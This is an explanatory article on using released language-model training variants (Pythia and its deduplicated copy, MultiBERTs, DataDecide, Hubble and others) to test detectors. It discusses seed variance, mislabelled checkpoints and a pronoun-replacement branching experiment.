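# Testing detectors on open language models that differ in one documented part of their pretraining

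## What released training variants are and what they can test

A training variant is a released language model whose training differed, in a way its developers documented, from that of a baseline model released with it. The developers may have removed duplicate documents from the training text, changed the pronouns in part of it, or mixed its sources in different proportions. Some suites also include reruns in which only the random seed changed. Researchers use these models to test detectors, which are methods for inferring something about a trained model, such as whether it has a bias or whether its training text included a certain document. When a detector finds a difference between a variant and its baseline, the documented change is the obvious explanation, but changing only the seed also produces differences. The larger those are, the less reason there is to attribute the detector's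 finding to the documented change.

### Pretraining, tokens, checkpoints and seeds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which sets those weights. The training text is enormous and is split into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch the computer adjusts the weights to make the same text slightly more probable. (BERT, an older model discussed below, learns to fill in hidden tokens instead, a difference that doesn't matter here.) Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model in *Pythia* on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of roughly two million tokens.

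A training run is one complete pretraining, from the starting weights to the end. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a run. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps after that. If the developers also saved the internal state of the training algorithm, someone can later resume training from a checkpoint, possibly with different text.

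A training run starts with random weights and uses text in shuffled order. The seed is the number from which the software generates these random choices, so changing only the seed gives a different model. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small Pythia models with new seeds. They point out that the training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore produces sequences that no other run contains. The data order and starting weights can also be varied separately. The model card, or description page, of EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three runs with 160 million parameters that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights.

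A run's recipe is everything about it except its seed, including the training text, the architecture and the settings. The runs in a comparison that share a recipe form an arm, and any two of them are a same-recipe pair. The seed standard deviation, written σ, is the standard deviation of a measurement across the runs in an arm. It depends on both the measurement and the recipe, so one recipe can have a small σ for accuracy on science questions and a large σ for gender bias.

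### Detectors and the need for ground truth

A detector is any procedure that uses a model's outputs, weights or activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text) to identify a property or a difference. Behavioural measures, the simplest kind, score what the model produces, such as how often it prefers a stereotyped pronoun. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech. Success suggests that the activations carry that information, though van der Wal and colleagues warn that a naively trained probe can fit labels even to random activations. Feature comparisons, often called model diffing, look for internal patterns present in one model and missing from another. Membership tests try to determine whether a model was trained on a given text, usually from the probability the model assigns to that text.

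Testing a detector requires cases where at least part of the right answer is already known. One common approach is to train a model to have a hidden habit, then see whether the detector finds it. But whoever plants the habit also chooses its kind and strength, and habits that are easy to plant may well be the ones that are easy to find. A documented difference in pretraining largely avoids this problem. Its cause is on record, sometimes down to the exact text, and it usually came about for reasons unrelated to the detector, as when duplicates were removed from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia.

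Suites vary in how independent the training text is of the measure. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. They generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions in their own behavioural test, so the training text and that test come from the same source. They held back another 1,503 questions, with no matching documents, to see whether the effect carried over. An unrelated probe applied to the same models is more independent of the training text, since the developers did not have that probe in mind.

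A more basic limit of every suite is that its documentation records what the developers changed, but not how the change affected the model. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the training text. Its documentation establishes that those documents were absent, but not which internal representations shifted as a result, how much of the same knowledge the model learned from the remaining text, or whether anything outside biology changed. So a detector that finds no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models may be right, and one that finds a difference may have picked up a chance effect of the random seed. Membership tests are an exception because they are supposed to report what was in the training text, so their results can be checked directly against the documentation.

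### How far these are natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the investigator's control assigns the difference under study, as when a law changes on one side of a border. Released variants are natural experiments for someone testing a detector, who did not decide which model would be trained on the duplicates and usually cannot afford to repeat the training.

These developers deliberately chose how their models would differ and tried to keep the rest of the recipe the same. Biderman and colleagues trained their suite twice, with and without duplicates in the data, so that others could compare the copies. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for research on the causal effect of removing data, and Tice and colleagues offer theirs for model diffing and probing. Comparing such models is much better than comparing whatever models happen to be available, which differ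 in data, optimiser and modelling decisions all at once, as Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *DataDecide*. The same problem arises for single texts. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) write in *Hubble* that it is hard to tell whether an ordinary model memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it kept recurring in training.

Even though the difference in training is assigned deliberately, comparing two variants falls short of a proper trial because most variants exist as a single training run. The comparison is like a carefully designed medical trial with one patient on each side. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues say that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that they lacked the resources to train with several seeds. Asking the models thousands of test questions does not solve the problem,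 because it measures the same two runs more precisely without showing how much results vary from run to run.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a detector gives one score for the baseline and another for the variant. A researcher could draw any of three conclusions from this.

The *difference claim* is that these two checkpoints differ. It concerns two particular files, and enough test questions in enough phrasings will settle it.

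The *recurrence claim* is that the difference would reappear, on average, if someone reran both recipes with new seeds. It is about the recipes rather than the particular models they produced. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between a model artifact and the procedure that created it.

The *attribution claim* is that the property comes from the named change, not from something else that changed along with it. Here, a training-caused property is one that models have because of a given feature of their training recipe, so calling a property training-caused requires both recurrence and attribution.

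Sellam and colleagues give an example that shows how little we learn from the difference claim. One BERT model scores 0.35 on a measure of gender bias, and a second, trained from scratch with an intervention against that bias, scores 0.30. In their actual study, the score is a correlation across 60 occupations. It is high when the system's pronoun decisions follow the real share of men and women in each job, and zero when the two are unrelated. The two models differ, so the difference claim holds, but that doesn't show whether the intervention worked.

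Write θ for a recipe's average score over all possible seeds, and e for whatever the particular seed added or took away. Then

observed gap = (θ_variant − θ_baseline) + (e_variant − e_baseline).

The recurrence claim is only about the first bracket, the difference due to the recipe. One run per arm isn't enough to separate it from the second bracket, the difference due to the seeds. If the seeds are independent and both arms have the same σ, the second bracket has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so two runs of the same recipe will typically differ by about that much.

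This measure is very noisy. Sellam and colleagues trained the plain recipe 25 times, and the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7 depending on the seed. Some of that spread comes from a small classifier that they train on top of BERT, but they find that pretraining itself contributes a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range of 0.6 over 25 runs puts σ at roughly 0.15. Two models trained with the plain recipe would then typically differ by about 0.21, and around four in five such pairs would differ by more than the drop from 0.35 to 0.30, even with no intervention in either model.

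None of this means that the intervention failed. The same researchers also trained 25 models from scratch on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. These models averaged 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the plain models. Averaging over 25 runs cuts the seed noise in each group to a fifth, so the gap of 0.23 is well beyond the noise, and the claim that the effect recurs across seeds looks safe for this test. It is harder to attribute the whole gap to the pronouns, because the two recipes also differed in another way. BERT's training hides some tokens in each sequence for the model to fill in, and the plain recipe hid up to 80 where the pronoun recipe hid 20. The pronoun swaps are probably responsible for most of the drop, but more seeds could not show this because every new run would repeat both changes.

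### Four designs

In *parallel runs from scratch*, the developers train the baseline and the variant separately, each from its own starting weights to the end. Pythia's two copies and the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* are examples. The change is present from the first step, so the comparison captures its effect over the whole of training. With several seeds per arm, one can average each arm and test the recurrence claim directly. A single run per arm supports only the difference claim, unless a usable estimate of σ is available from elsewhere.

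Giving both arms the same seed probably does little to remove stray differences between them when their training text differs, because adding or deleting documents reorders the rest. Tice and colleagues mention reshuffled data as a possible source of stray changes in the abilities of the variants they trained from scratch.

*Branches from a shared checkpoint.* To make a branch, researchers load a saved checkpoint and resume training with something changed. The branch and the original share their weights and training history up to the split, so subtracting one model's score from the other's largely cancels the chance effects of that history. Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in the branch's training text but otherwise kept the same remaining text in the same order. They argue that without this control, they could not be confident that they had measured only the effect of the pronouns.

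Repeated branching lets researchers compare each branch with its own parent. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 plain models for another 50,000 steps on pronoun-swapped text. The parents' scores (0.1 to 0.7) overlap considerably with the branches' scores (0.0 to 0.4), but nearly every branch scored lower than its own parent, by 0.16 on average. Sellam and colleagues call this comparison paired, and a comparison of separate runs unpaired. However, the branches had extra training steps that the parents did not. Biderman and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the end of the run instead of adding to it. Even a carefully made branch can only show what a change does late in training, and the same change from the start might have a different effect. A single branch from a single checkpoint also can't establish that an effect recurs, since another parent might have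 responded differently.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. Researchers can use them to test a detector on many documented differences and check whether its scores vary more between recipes than between seeds. In some of the recipes, one text collection makes up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the mixture. If a detector responds to that collection, its scores should rise with the collection's share, which is less likely to happen by chance than a difference between one pair of models.

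Three seeds give a poor estimate of σ for any single recipe. Pooling across recipes helps if their results vary by similar amounts across seeds, which should be checked. A gap between two recipes is easier to attribute when they differ in one known way, such as whether the same collection includes computer code. Collections from different sources differ in their documents, filtering and deduplication, so a gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

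*Randomised insertions within one run.* Wei and colleagues prepared a large stock of texts, such as book passages and invented biographies, and randomly chose which of them to insert into the training text and how many times, from zero to 256. Of the four designs, this is the closest to a true experiment, because the inserted texts differ from the omitted ones only by chance. The experimental units are individual texts, thousands of them inside one model. If a membership test scores the inserted texts higher by more than chance would explain, it has detected an effect of training, and one run is enough to show this for that model.

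However, randomising within a single run works only for properties that attach to individual texts, such as memorisation. It cannot be used to test a model's overall gender bias, which is a property of the whole model. A single run also does not show whether a model trained with another seed would memorise the same texts to the same degree.

### The main suites

Developers often combine these designs. *Hubble* includes models trained with and without insertions, and *Alignment Pretraining* includes branches that differ from the baseline only in the last part of training. For the recurrence claim, the number of runs per arm is the column to check first. If an arm has only one run, σ has to come from another suite, which may not match exactly. For example, *PolyPythias* reruns only the Pythia recipe that keeps duplicates, so the deduplicated arm still has one run at every size. In the table,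 M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Suite | What differs | Model sizes | Runs per arm | Checkpoints released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, from Sellam and colleagues | Seed only | BERT-Base (12 layers) | 25 | Final one for every run; 28 more for each of five runs |
| Pythia, from Biderman and colleagues | Duplicate documents kept or removed; pronouns altered in late branches | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 1 | 154 per full run |
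| PolyPythias, from van der Wal and colleagues | Seed only; at 160M also data order alone or starting weights alone | 14M to 410M, five sizes | 10, counting the original Pythia run; 3 new runs each for data order alone and starting weights alone | 154 per run |
| DataDecide, from Magnusson and colleagues | Sources, mixture, deduplication and filtering, in 25 recipes | 4M to 1B, 14 sizes | 3; below 1B, two of the three stop early | More than 30,000 in all |
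| Hubble, from Wei and colleagues | Chosen texts inserted or not, and when; size of the training text | 1B and 8B | 1 | Final and intermediate |
| Deep Ignorance, from O'Brien and colleagues | How strictly a filter removed biology documents | 6.9B | 1 | Final; intermediate ones for most models |
| Alignment Pretraining, from Tice and colleagues | Amount and kind of text about AI systems, and when it enters | 6.9B | 1 | Finished models |

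## What differs between Pythia and its deduplicated copy

Before testing a detector on a variant, a researcher needs to know every way it differs from its baseline, and the variant's name describes only some of these differences. Pythia's deduplicated copy is a good case to practise on because its developers released enough material to check much of the documentation. Biderman and colleagues trained one model of each size on the Pile and one on a version of it without near-duplicates. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the two models of each size have the same hyperparameters, which are settings such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The developers released the tokenised text and a script that rebuilds every training batch, so anyone can look up which text a given checkpoint was trained on.

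Nominally, Pythia and its deduplicated copy differ only in the duplicates in their training data, but removing those duplicates changed other things too, and some of the released files don't match their labels.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing, at a threshold of 0.87. The method treats each document as a set of short, overlapping word sequences. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

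J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Computing J for every pair of documents in the Pile would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. MinHash gives every sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest in each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined has the same chance of getting the smallest number, and the two minima match when that sequence occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore J, and the share of matches over many different numberings approximates it. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts documents into buckets according to groups of these minima, so the software compares only documents that share a bucket.

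Two documents of equal length reach a J of 0.87 when they share about 93 per cent of their sequences. This threshold catches an article reposted under a new header but misses a software licence pasted into thousands of otherwise different files. A passage can therefore still occur many times in the deduplicated Pile, so anyone testing a memorisation detector should count occurrences of the passage itself in both corpora.

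### What changed along with the duplicates

Deduplication shrank the corpus by more than a third, but Biderman and colleagues trained both arms for the same 143,000 steps. The table follows from their figures. (They put the standard Pile at 334 billion tokens in one place and 300 billion in another. The second figure is the amount of text each model read.)

| | Standard arm | Deduplicated arm |
|---|---|---|
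| Tokens in the corpus | 334 billion | 207 billion |
| Tokens read in training | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Passes over the corpus | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Share of the corpus never read | About 10% | None |
| Where repetition comes from | Copies within the corpus | A second pass over about 45% of the corpus |

Both final models were therefore trained on repeated text, so comparing them doesn't contrast repeated text with unrepeated text. If shuffling scattered the copies at random through the standard Pile, the standard arm, which was trained on 90 per cent of it, would have covered between 186 and 197 billion tokens of distinct text, depending on whether most copies belong to a few documents or come in pairs. The other 100 to 115 billion tokens would be repeats. The deduplicated arm was trained on 207 billion distinct tokens and then on 93 billion of them again. These totals are close, and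 the main difference is how the repetition is spread. Some documents recur many times in the standard arm, while none appears more than twice in the deduplicated arm, apart from near-copies that fell below the threshold.

Deduplication also changed the mix of sources. The Pile draws on 22 sources, some of them deliberately repeated to give them more weight. Deduplication undoes this weighting and removes more text from sources that contain many copies. If a probe for legal or encyclopaedic language gives different results in the two arms, the reason may be that one arm was trained on more of that kind of text.

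The order and packing of the training data also differ, because removing documents reshuffles the rest. Only models trained on the same version of the dataset saw the same data in the same order, although the documentation describes this as true of all the models.

Pythia and its deduplicated copy appear to have the same starting weights. The project's README, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives 1234 as the seed for the Pythia models. An undated web write-up, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compares the weights of the two 2.8B models from the suite's first release using cosine similarity (1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction). The similarity was 0.993 after 1,000 steps, far too high for models with unrelated starting weights. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.43, so the two models diverged even if they started from the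 same weights.

### Where the files and labels disagree

EleutherAI trained the suite twice. In spring 2023 it replaced the first version, which it kept under the label v0, after finding inconsistencies between model sizes. Biderman and colleagues list the changes. In v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the 6.9B and 12B models but stopped at a tenth of its maximum for the smaller ones. The new runs also used Flash Attention, a faster way of computing the same operation. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance between the versions, but a detector may respond to differences that don't affect benchmark scores. Comparing a v0 baseline with a current deduplicated model therefore tests these changes along with deduplication. The step labels also differ from the actual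 step counts for the three v0 sizes with larger batches. Their checkpoint named step 1000 is step 500, renamed so that equal labels mean equal amounts of text.

The 1B pair may differ in numerical precision as well as data. According to the README, all models were trained in fp16, a 16-bit number format, except pythia-1b. That model used bf16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision, because its loss (prediction error) had spiked irrecoverably in fp16. The README mentions only the standard 1B model, so the configuration files need to be checked to see whether its deduplicated partner also used bf16.

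The most serious problem is with the 2.8B pair. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test for whether a model was trained on particular data in a particular order. It relies on models retaining slightly more of the text from late in training. For Pythia, the researchers sampled 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens from a run's training data. They measured the probability the model under test assigned to each sequence, relative to an independent reference model, and correlated this with the step at which the sequence appeared. Since the order was random, a model that never trained in that order should show no correlation beyond chance, so the test gives a p-value without any retraining.

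The 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models labelled as deduplicated all matched the deduplicated order. The 2.8B model with the same label had a p-value of 0.91 for the deduplicated order and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for the standard one, so Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that it probably trained on the standard Pile. Their claim concerns a single file, so one run is enough to support it.

The web write-up reaches the same conclusion with a different test. Its author restarted the 2.8B model from its released starting weights, trained it briefly on each corpus, and measured which result was closer to the published checkpoints. Training on the standard Pile came closer in every hardware and software setup tried with both corpora, though by tiny margins (a cosine similarity of 0.999994 against 0.999992 in the closest reproduction). As a control, the author repeated the test on the deduplicated 70M model, and there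 the deduplicated Pile came closer. The author calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive", but together with the order test it leaves little doubt.

The same write-up reports corrupted files for the *standard* 2.8B model. In one file format, each checkpoint was a copy of the supposedly deduplicated model at the same step. In the others, every checkpoint was nearly identical to that model's final one. A researcher who downloaded both 2.8B models could have compared a model with itself. A working detector would have found no difference, and the researcher might have blamed the detector or concluded that deduplication has no effect. EleutherAI was fixing the files when the author wrote. The v0 pair looks safer at this size because the author noticed no problem with either model, and the deduplicated one passes the order test (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹).

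This mix-up also allows a comparison between training on the same data and training on different data. The v0 standard model and the mislabelled current model were probably trained on the same text from the same starting weights, yet the cosine similarity between their final weights was only 0.46. It was 0.43 for the two v0 models, which were trained on different corpora. At step 64,000, the probable same-data pair was the less similar of the two, at 0.33 compared with 0.37. Similarity between weights late in training is therefore a poor way to detect what data a model was trained on.

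The smallest models have a similar labelling problem. EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models later, and its README lists them as standard. But Pythia Paths, a third-party page that tracks the suite's files, reports that until February 2026 the repositories with those names held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Van der Wal and colleagues used those models as the original run in their seed study, but trained their nine new runs per size on the standard Pile. Comparing the original run with the reruns at 14M and 31M therefore changes the data as well as the seed. The old models now have the suffix "deduped". The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still says that the model has no standard counterpart, although the nine 14M reruns were trained on the standard Pile.

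The data files can also differ from their documentation. The README says an end-of-document token separates documents, but markschoene found none in the shuffled deduplicated data, according to *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, a report on the project's GitHub page. Anyone testing how models handle document boundaries should first check both corpora for these tokens.

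### A checklist for other suites

Most of these problems would have shown up in checks that cost far less than a training run. The same checks work for any pair of variants:

1. Compare the weights. Two arms that are almost identical late in training, or a run whose checkpoints are all the same, point to an upload error.
2. Confirm the training data from the model itself. If the developers released the data order, the correlation test above will do this.
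3. Compare the two configuration files line by line, including batch size, learning-rate schedule, number format and software version. A summary on a model card can leave out an exception.
4. Work out how many tokens each corpus holds, how many each model read, and how many passes that makes. Equal training length and equal exposure to the text are different things, and a change in corpus size makes it impossible to have both.
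5. Count the tokens from each source before and after the change. Filters rarely remove the same share of everything.
6. Read a few training batches from each arm and check how documents are ordered, joined and separated.
7. Look through the repository's history and open issues for renamed, retrained or replaced models, then record the exact file version used. The name alone may later lead to a different model.
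8. Match checkpoints by tokens read and by position in the learning-rate schedule. In DataDecide, for instance, the last checkpoint of a seed that stopped early doesn't correspond to the end of a full run.
9. Count the runs in each arm, and check whether models of different sizes share a data order. If they do, they aren't independent repeats.

A pair can still be useful if these checks turn up a difference. Some differences can't plausibly affect a given detector, and others push its results in the opposite direction from the finding. It is important to list the differences before seeing the detector's results, when there is no temptation to dismiss the inconvenient ones.

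### Comparing checkpoints around the second pass

Biderman and colleagues suggest studying deduplication by comparing checkpoints just before and just after the deduplicated arm begins its second pass. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the first pass ends at about

207,000,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ 98,705 steps.

The corpus size is rounded to the nearest billion tokens, so the boundary could be up to about 240 steps earlier or later. It still falls between the checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 99,000.

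The checkpoint at step 98,000 may be more useful for comparing the arms than the final one. By then the deduplicated arm has trained on nearly its whole corpus once, with no repeats. The standard arm has trained on the same number of tokens, but roughly 50 to 80 billion of them are repeats by the estimate above. Comparing the arms at this step therefore contrasts text with and without duplicates, although the mix of sources still differs.

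Comparing checkpoints *within* the deduplicated arm answers another question, namely what a second reading does. Both checkpoints come from one run, so they share its starting weights and its history up to the boundary. But at step 99,000 the model has reread only about 0.3 per cent of the corpus, too little to move most measures. By step 120,000 it has reread about 22 per cent, but it has also had 21,000 more steps of training at a falling learning rate. The standard arm went through the same schedule, so one can subtract its change over the same steps:

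(deduplicated, later − deduplicated, earlier) − (standard, later − standard, earlier).

This removes any effect the extra training has equally on both arms, but not chance differences in how the two runs develop. It also doesn't compare training with repeated text to training without it, because the standard arm's data contains duplicates throughout.

For memorisation and membership tests, the second pass allows a better comparison. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that each pass was shuffled independently, so chance determined which texts the model had seen twice by step 120,000 and which it had seen only once. A researcher can compare the two groups within that checkpoint, by the same reasoning as for Hubble's random insertions. However, the texts seen twice are also the ones the model saw most recently, so the scores alone can't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency.

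### What the pair has shown

Biderman and colleagues evaluated both arms on eight standard benchmarks and found no clear benefit from deduplication and no sign that the second pass hurt performance. The lack of benefit surprised them, because other researchers had reported that deduplicated data gives better models. One explanation they offer is that the sources the Pile repeats on purpose may be worth repeating. The similar totals of repeated text in the two arms may also help explain the result.

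A large benefit from deduplication is unlikely, because it should have shown up at most of the eight model sizes, even with only one run per size in each arm. The results are much weaker evidence against a small benefit, because all the models in an arm share one data order, and chance effects of that order could affect every size. The 2.8B comparison may also have been between two models trained on the standard Pile.

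The same mislabelling may affect another of their findings. In the deduplicated suite, they compared a model's accuracy on a question with how often the relevant terms appeared in its training text. A correlation emerged about 65,000 steps into training, and only in models of 2.8B parameters or more. If the 2.8B model read the standard Pile, they probably counted its terms in the wrong corpus. The larger models don't have this problem, so the general pattern may well hold, but the size at which it begins is less certain.

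Biderman and colleagues' main result on memorisation was that training order has little effect on it. They had expected models to memorise more of the text that came late in training. To test this, they gave the 12B model in each arm the first 32 tokens of every training sequence, checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly, and counted the memorised sequences in each batch. In both arms the counts closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The researchers concluded that developers can't protect sensitive text by placing it early in training.

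The order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues depends on training order having at least a slight effect on the model. This is compatible with the Poisson result, because order seems to matter enough to identify a model but too little to protect a given text from memorisation. The order test picks up small shifts in probability across 100,000 sequences, whereas the Poisson check counts only exact reproductions of 32 tokens. The Poisson check also ignores the order of the batches, so a slow rise in memorisation would only widen the distribution of counts a little.

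The order test also allows a rough comparison of the two arms. At 6.9B, the p-values for each model's own data order are 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴² in the standard arm and 7.7 × 10⁻¹³⁵ in the deduplicated arm. With 100,000 sequences, both correspond to a correlation of about 0.08. In the v0 models of the same size, the correlation is about 0.05 in both arms. Retraining with a different learning-rate schedule and other small changes therefore changed this correlation much more than deduplication did. There is only one run for each combination of version and arm, so this comparison could miss a small effect of deduplication, and the gap between versions could be partly chance.

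Studies that use a single arm can't fill this gap. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used all eight Pythia sizes and scored about 10,000 Pile sequences by how much of each continuation a model reproduced. In the 12B model, the scores of memorised sequences rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as their repetitions increased from 0 to 60. But text that recurs 60 times tends to be boilerplate, which is easier to predict anyway.

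## Resuming training from a shared checkpoint with altered pronouns

Biderman and colleagues also used Pythia for a much narrower comparison than the one between its two corpora. They loaded a late checkpoint of a model trained on the deduplicated corpus, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining training text with feminine ones, and resumed training on that text in its original order.

This design leaves few recipe differences to find. It is harder to determine how the new pronouns affected the benchmark scores and how much the scores would have changed without them.

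### Making the branches

Biderman and colleagues made branches of the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, each replacing the last 21 billion tokens, or 7 per cent, of training. They also made a longer branch of the 1.4B model, replacing the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 per cent. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the short branches cover the last 10,000 of the 143,000 steps and the long one the last 30,000.

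The resumed runs loaded the optimiser state along with the weights. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages from recent steps and uses them to set the next change to each weight. Without these averages, a resumed run would update its weights differently from the original run, even on identical text.

The deduplicated models began their second pass over the corpus near step 98,700, before any of the branches split off, so they had already trained on every altered document once with its original pronouns. The learning rate had also fallen most of the way to its minimum. The experiment therefore shows how far text seen late in training can shift what a model has already learned.

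EleutherAI released both 1.4B branches and, in the model card for the shorter one, advises using it only to study the influence of gendered pronouns. Anyone using a branch for this should first check which version of the 1.4B model it came from. The weights in EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023) date from 9 March 2023, three weeks before the developers replaced the first version of the suite. Biderman and colleagues reran all their analyses on the new models, so the weights may be a branch of the new 1.4B model that was uploaded early, or they may be a branch of the old one. Comparing them with both versions should show which, because a branch that split off late in training should be much closer to the model it came from.

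### The benchmarks and the results

Neither of the two bias benchmarks was designed for models that predict the next token, so Biderman and colleagues adapted both.

WinoBias tests whether a system relies on occupational stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its sentences come in a pro-stereotypical version and an anti-stereotypical one with the pronoun swapped. Biderman and colleagues kept only the pro-stereotypical sentences and turned them into multiple-choice questions. In their example, a mover greets a librarian and asks the librarian where the books are. The prompt then asks whether "him" or "her" (the stereotypical choice) could replace "the librarian", and whichever word the model gives the higher probability counts as its answer. The score is the share of stereotypical answers, so 1 means every answer was stereotypical and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

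CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the lower perplexity, meaning that it assigns the wording a higher probability. Biderman and colleagues used the gender pairs from a revised English version, which other researchers had produced after criticism of the original's validity.

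The WinoBias score fell in every branch. In the 6.9B model, it went from pro-stereotypical to anti-stereotypical during the altered training. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with higher scores. Biderman and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its exact amount.

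They attribute both patterns to the greater capacity of larger models. On WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotypical bias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, they suggest that larger models are more biased because they learn the correlations in their training text more strongly. Each explanation could be true of its own benchmark, but since greater capacity is used to explain opposite trends, neither trend gives it much support.

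The researchers checked whether the altered text had damaged the models using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. Accuracy showed no major dips. (The main text mentions a marginal decrease in perplexity, which would be an improvement, but this is presumably a slip.) The altered text therefore did little harm to language modelling on this test, but LAMBADA isn't designed to measure whether a model still uses masculine pronouns where they belong.

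### What one-way replacement does to the scores

Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and left feminine ones unchanged, although they sometimes call this a swap. As a result, "he" and "him" all but disappeared from the rest of training. This could lower the WinoBias score without weakening any association between gender and occupation.

Suppose there are 100 questions, half about stereotypically female occupations and half about stereotypically male ones. The original model gives the stereotypical answer to 40 questions in each half, for a score of 0.80. Altered training then makes "her" more probable by the same amount for every occupation. The model might now answer "her" to 48 questions about female occupations and "him" to only 22 about male occupations. Its score would drop to 0.70, although it would still distinguish the two kinds of occupation as sharply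 as before. If the shift continued until every answer was "her", the score would be 0.50, which counts as no bias on the benchmark.

A uniform shift toward "her" can't take the score below 0.50 on an evenly split set of questions. The 6.9B model's anti-stereotypical score is therefore the best sign that more than the overall frequency of "her" changed, although an uneven split or chance could also explain a score slightly below 0.50. Scoring stereotypically female and male occupations separately would help distinguish a general preference for "her" from a weaker stereotype, and it needs no further training. A general preference raises the share of stereotypical answers for female occupations and lowers it for male ones, whereas a weaker stereotype lowers both.

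English grammar makes the problem worse. "Him" becomes "her", and "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". After replacement, "her" appears in its original uses, in place of "him", and in place of most uses of "his", while "him" is almost gone. The answer options in the WinoBias prompt are "him" and "her", so the adapted benchmark is especially sensitive to a change in word frequency.

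The nouns and names also stayed the same, so the altered text would refer to a king or a Mr Smith as "she". A model trained on it may learn that a pronoun need not match the person it refers to, which is different from learning that a mover may be a woman.

Two-sided augmentation avoids much of this. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes a version for BERT that pairs each sentence with a copy in which the gendered words are swapped. For example, a sentence about a guy programming at his computer is paired with one about a woman programming at hers. The nouns change with the pronouns, and neither gender becomes more frequent. Sellam and colleagues also avoided a one-way change by swapping pronouns at random.

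A researcher who tests a detector on the Pythia branches should therefore decide in advance which property the detector should find. A measure of how readily the model produces "her" should show a large difference. A probe for occupational stereotypes might correctly find no difference, and the fall in benchmark scores would not by itself make that result a failure.

### The missing unaltered branch

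Biderman and colleagues compared each altered branch with the original model at the end of training. A better baseline would be a second branch, resumed from the same checkpoint on the unaltered text, because large training runs don't repeat exactly, even on the same data. Graphics processors add up long lists of rounded numbers, and the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can vary when many processors share the work. A resumed run may also use different software or a different number of processors.

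In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of pretraining in OLMo 2, a fully open model family. Their results differed from run to run even with the same initial state and the same batches in the same order. They attribute this variation to distributing the training across processors. They therefore ran the training more than once on the original text, as a control, and on each altered version, then compared the averages.

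Some of their results on factual questions show how much the choice of baseline matters. They picked questions that a model had just begun to answer correctly at a given checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100 per cent. They then repeated the preceding stretch of training on unaltered text. Average accuracy across three question sets was then 89 to 90 per cent for the 1B model and 78 to 85 per cent for the 7B model. If they had used the original checkpoint as the baseline, they would have blamed the altered text for a loss of 10 to 22 points that occurred without it.

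The loss is that large partly because they chose questions that the model already answered correctly, so random changes could only lower the score. The opposite happened on questions that the model had not yet learned, where repeating the training on unaltered text raised accuracy from zero to between 12 and 21 per cent. Biderman and colleagues scored whole benchmarks, so the random changes in their experiment would partly cancel. How much random change remains is unknown for Pythia, because they ran each altered branch only once and never ran an unaltered one.

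The WinoBias score fell at all four sizes. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would fall one time in sixteen. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because the four models trained on the same altered text in the same order. A consistent problem with resuming training, such as a change of software, could also shift all four scores in the same direction.

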